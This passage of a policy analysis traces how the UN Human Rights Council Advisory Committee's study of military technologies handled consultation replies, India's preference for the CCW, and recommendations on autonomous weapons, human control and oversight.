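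The dialogue covered all of the Committee's work, so the countries on this list did not necessarily comment on the military study, let alone support it. Only the text of India's statement is available. India took note of the report and repeated that the CCW was the appropriate forum, but it also thanked the Committee and reaffirmed its support. The other States' silence or unavailable speeches are not evidence that they agreed with either side.

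### Military AI at the UN in June 2026

The General Assembly had meanwhile opened a broader discussion of military AI. Under its resolution 80/58, the UN's disarmament office held an exchange in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, open to States, international organisations, the ICRC, academics, companies and civil society. Participants could discuss every military use of AI, including software that helps people choose targets, while the CCW group had a narrower remit. The exchange is therefore a useful test of whether arms-control officials and diplomats would take up human rights law if they had a wider subject.

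According to Joris and colleagues, delegates addressed human rights only slightly. The resolution recognises that both humanitarian law and human rights law apply to AI in the military domain, and most delegations affirmed this, which counts against India's claim that only one of them governs. But the legal discussion was mostly about whether AI helps or hinders compliance with humanitarian law, and delegates mentioned privacy and freedom of expression only in passing. They largely treated data as a technical input and paid little attention to companies. The United States, Israel and most of the large technology firms in the sector did not actively participate.

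These observers were not neutral. Siatitsa and Falchetta work for Privacy International, which was lobbying at the event, and Joris works for ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression. They did offer an innocent explanation for what they saw. They noted that a disarmament office had convened the meeting and that most of the invited speakers specialized in humanitarian law. This explanation also supports holding a separate human rights discussion, since the choice of forum affects who gets invited.

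They were less convincing when they argued that military AI rules should build on existing AI rules, such as the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and a 2024 General Assembly resolution. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, the convention leaves out national defence, and the resolution was about non-military AI. States had repeatedly chosen to keep military and civilian AI separate. That choice doesn't cancel their human rights obligations, but it suggests that India's preference for separate military talks is common.

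Privacy International argued the opposite at the exchange. Its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes human rights law as binding in peace and war and throughout the life of an AI system. In *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military domain* (2026), the group called for a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and strictly regulate others, and for a moratorium on AI for the use of force, including decision-support systems, until there were adequate rules and safeguards. It also asked States to stop using "defence" or "national security" as a blanket excuse to avoid regulation, and companies to stop supplying such systems in the meantime. Human Rights Watch also briefed participants on the dangers of military AI, according to AI Catalog's *Human Rights Watch briefs UN on risks of AI in military domain*.

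### The CCW decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, after five days of negotiation, the parties to the CCW agreed to start work on an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, as AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported. This helps India's argument because there is now a drafting process that another forum could conceivably disrupt, whereas the expert group had produced little beyond its guiding principles when India first addressed the Committee.

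The commitment is weak, however. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and that the parties settled on a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explained that the resulting rules could be legally binding or optional. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch was also disappointed. The CCW's great advantage is that all the major military powers take part, but this also means that any one of them can hold up the result.

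The conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it leaves open to regulation. The CCW is a sensible place for this work, but the work does not cover military AI that is not part of a weapon, or the police and border forces that the Committee had first wanted to study.

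## What the consultations contributed to the final report

In its final report, the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee agreed with respondents on several general points, including human control over weapons and a larger role for national human rights institutions. It did not take up the proposal for a Special Rapporteur, and none of its eleven recommendations assigns a task to the Human Rights Council. The recommendations mostly concern national rules, companies and the arms-control forums that India preferred.

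### What the report covers

The report follows a military technology from its first design to its disposal. The Committee wanted human rights considered at every stage, including the last, when discarded equipment can contain toxic materials or personal data, or end up with users who should not have it. Besides AI, autonomous weapons, and policing and border control, the Committee examined five other subjects:

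- human enhancement, such as drugs and brain implants, which soldiers may not be free to refuse;
- cognitive warfare, meaning attempts to control what an opponent perceives and thinks, which increasingly affect civilians;
- biotechnology, where AI could contribute to biological weapons that existing detection systems miss;
- nuclear command, where AI could leave people too little time to exercise real control over a decision to respond;
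- directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and microwave beams, which can burn or blind people.

The known replies to the questionnaire focused on autonomous weapons and surveillance. On these five subjects, the Committee mostly cited academic articles and think-tank papers, so much of the material probably came from the drafters' own research.

### What the footnotes credit

Only two of the report's 76 footnotes credit a written submission by name. One cites the Digital Rights Alliance in a passage where the Committee wrote that States have a duty to work out how existing law applies to each technology, and that national human rights institutions should play an important part in this work. The other cites Privacy International for the issues that autonomous weapons raise, including human dignity and control and the rights to life, privacy and a remedy.

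The second credit is a little odd, because Privacy International's main concern was the blurred line between military and civilian technology. The Committee also discussed this subject but cited other sources, including two journal articles. It cited the Moroccan conference summary by IRES for the point that innovation can't be confined to a purely military field.

Other passages resemble the replies without crediting them. The Committee warned, as the Alliance had, that autonomous weapons could spread to policing and border control. It described companies that play down risks in their rush to sell products, and noted a UN working group's finding that arms companies often neglect proper human rights checks. These similarities do not prove influence, since the Committee had proposed studying police and border technology before anyone answered the questionnaire. Some of the 22 replies may still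 have shaped passages that do not credit them.

The drafters' own earlier work is easier to trace. The section on human enhancement cites a Geneva Academy research brief co-written by Costas Trascasas, a member of the drafting group. It also relies on the Committee's study of neurotechnology, for which she was Rapporteur. The footnotes do not cite Harper's 2023 evidence to the Committee.

The ICRC publications cited in the footnotes include a 2016 paper on autonomous weapons, a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict and a 2020 joint study with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on limits to autonomy. The Committee used the 2016 paper to support one of its central legal claims, that every State must make sure new military technologies do not violate international law.

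### Requests and outcomes

| Request | Made by | Outcome in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Create a Special Rapporteur on military technologies | Digital Rights Alliance, Australian Human Rights Commission | Not recommended |
| Ban autonomous weapons that are incompatible with the law | Digital Rights Alliance, Australian Human Rights Commission | No development or deployment without meaningful human control |
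| Have an independent international board audit algorithmic systems | Digital Rights Alliance | Notes the lack of international oversight but proposes no board |
| Consider who should be liable for harm by autonomous weapons | Digital Rights Alliance | Discussed but left open |
| Make partnerships between governments and companies more transparent | Privacy International | Recommends company reporting and independent verification |
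| Leave the subject to the CCW and its expert group | India | Wants human rights law included in the group's discussions |

In the report's firmest recommendation, the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee wrote that States must not develop or deploy autonomous weapons unless they operate under meaningful human control. This requirement is harder to evade than the Alliance's ban because a State could not comply merely by declaring its weapons lawful.

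Much depends on what counts as meaningful control, and the Committee acknowledged that the CCW's expert group had not agreed on a meaning. It listed elements that others had proposed, such as limits on targets and on where a weapon may operate, and compulsory human supervision, but did not choose among them. It also called for binding rules without specifying whether it meant national laws or a treaty, although it had cited the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026.

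Human control may not resolve the legal questions about autonomous weapons. The Committee noted a serious dispute about whether anyone can build and use these weapons in full compliance with international law. It wrote that new rules might have to prohibit technologies that do not meet international legal standards, but it did not recommend a complete ban on autonomous weapons.

#### Liability

The Committee discussed the Alliance's question about liability at some length, mostly in relation to States. The expert group had agreed that a State is responsible for its own unlawful acts involving autonomous weapons. The Committee thought it was still unclear how this would apply when a weapon behaves in ways people could not predict, because the law of State responsibility is built around human conduct.

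This accountability problem may be smaller than the Committee suggested. Deploying an unpredictable weapon is a human decision, and a proposal in the expert group would have made States answerable for what their forces do with such weapons. Holding an individual criminally responsible is harder, especially if nobody can reconstruct how the system chose its target. The Committee also recognised that difficulty, but it recommended only that States create effective ways to prevent harm and hold people accountable.

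#### Who would check the technology

The most surprising omission from the final report is the idea of appointing a Special Rapporteur. The Committee found that the lack of international oversight hinders enforcement of the law, particularly where national rules are weak. Appointing an independent expert would have been a modest response, and the Committee did not explain why it left the idea out.

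It recommended that independent bodies such as national human rights institutions lead assessments of every type of military technology, and that States use the results to prevent harm and suspend high-risk systems. This would give the Alliance's members a large new role, but it would probably work worst in the countries that most need outside scrutiny, because governments that resist regulation are unlikely to support strong national institutions.

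Even a well-funded institution would need technical staff and access to military secrets. The Committee asked States to strengthen these bodies' oversight capacity but did not address access to classified information. It also asked States to prioritise sharing their legal reviews of new technologies, which would help reduce the secrecy that the Australian Human Rights Commission had criticised. It did not specify whether States should share the reviews with the public or only with other governments.

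The recommendations to companies have a similar weakness. Companies should identify and prevent harm to human rights, adopt measurable safeguards, and offset the industry's secrecy as far as possible through reporting and independent checks. If defence classification restricts testing for severe risks, a company should coordinate with the national authorities before making the product available. Those authorities may include the ministry buying the product, so coordinating with them is not an independent check.

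#### Human rights in arms-control talks

The Committee observed that human rights were still largely missing from the expert group's discussions and recommended including them. It made the same recommendation for other negotiations on military technology, and specifically named a working group on emerging technologies in the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss arms control.

The Committee partly conceded to India's view of where the work belongs by not asking States to move any negotiation to the Human Rights Council. In its section on policing, it also wrote that humanitarian law is the main law governing force in armed conflict, which is close to India's position on battlefield killing. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether human rights law should have a place in the arms-control forums.

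There is little sign so far that the CCW has taken up the recommendation, and its conference president described the work agreed in November 2026 in terms of humanitarian law.

### Where the recommendations are weaker than the analysis

The Committee went further in its analysis than in its recommendations. In the section on human enhancement, it cited its own neurotechnology study and wrote that concern for soldiers' dignity and consent should lead to a specific ban on coercive uses and to bans or restrictions on voluntary ones.

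The matching recommendation is much softer, since a government could satisfy it by considering a ban and rejecting it. It calls for States and international organisations to consider binding or otherwise effective measures against technologies that carry a substantial risk of misuse, harm or irreparable damage. The examples are mass surveillance that violates privacy, and biotechnology and neurotechnology that threaten people's physical or mental integrity, especially under coercion.

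The scope is also very broad, since almost any technology with both military and civilian uses carries some risk of misuse. The Committee did not explain how large the risk must be before a State should act. A narrower recommendation, such as a ban on forced brain implants, would have been easier to apply and probably easier for governments to accept.

Some of the gaps that the Committee identified have no matching recommendation:

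- It criticised the lack of transparent procurement strategies that cover the whole military supply chain and include human rights safeguards. The recommendations do not mention procurement, although the Alliance had argued that States' obligations apply when they buy technology.
- It described environmental damage as a critical gap in the human rights framework, citing energy use, mining, water for cooling data centres and hazardous waste. It called for disclosure and monitoring in that passage, but none of the final recommendations is specifically about the environment.

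One recommendation addresses a concern absent from the known replies. The Committee warned that countries with few resources could suffer disproportionately from technologies they had little part in developing. It asked States to share knowledge, provide technical help and address destabilising effects if they had the means.

### Changes after the February draft

The Committee had five months to revise the draft of 13 February 2025. The final version keeps the findings that Raja reported on missing international standards and weak national regulation. It also mentions the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and B-Tech, a UN human rights office project that gives technology companies guidance on applying them. The Committee considered both important but not enough to fill the gap.

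The clearest change is that the final report refers to compliance with international law in general, where the draft stated that "compliance with IHRL and IHL is essential" (international human rights law and international humanitarian law). The drafters made the same substitution in a passage on misuse of the technologies and another on national safeguards.

The new wording covers more law, such as arms-control treaties, but is less explicit about human rights. India might have welcomed the change, but it was probably not a concession on the main dispute, because the final report repeatedly refers to human rights law elsewhere. The drafters may just have been trying to shorten the text.

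The final report may also have changed the wording on human control. The draft called for legal standards to ensure "meaningful human control" during deployment and use, then warned about the loss of such control. The Arabic version of the final report uses a word closer to "oversight" in the first passage and "control" in the second. Oversight can be a weaker requirement, since a person may supervise a system without being able to stop it in time. But the difference could come from the translator, and the recommendation on autonomous weapons still requires control.

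The drafters also seem to have shifted the discussion of dual use towards companies. According to Raja, the draft noted that civilian use of military technology complicates the legal obligations of States and others. The final text is about the difficulty of dividing responsibility between States and private actors.

### No known follow-up by the Council

No Council resolution or new mandate is known to have followed the study in 2025 or 2026. The session that received it produced 35 resolutions, two decisions and one President's statement (UN Geneva, 2025). The statement, *Reports of the Advisory Committee* (UN Human Rights Council, 2025), took note of the Committee's two latest session reports and two research proposals, but did not mention the military study. One of the proposals, which the Committee had adopted in February, was about making economic, social and cultural rights easier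 to enforce in court.

The report contained no request for Council action, so the lack of follow-up is not strong evidence that States rejected it. But without follow-up, no one was responsible for promoting the recommendations. Four of the eleven drafters, including Palummo, had terms ending in 2025, and the Council elected new Committee members as the session closed that October.

Before the Human Rights Council's September 2026 session, the UN human rights office said that constraints prevented it from organising the Advisory Committee's 35th session, according to the United Nations' *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*. The Council still scheduled its annual dialogue with the Committee for 24 September, but the study on the programme was about technology-facilitated gender-based violence, not military technologies.
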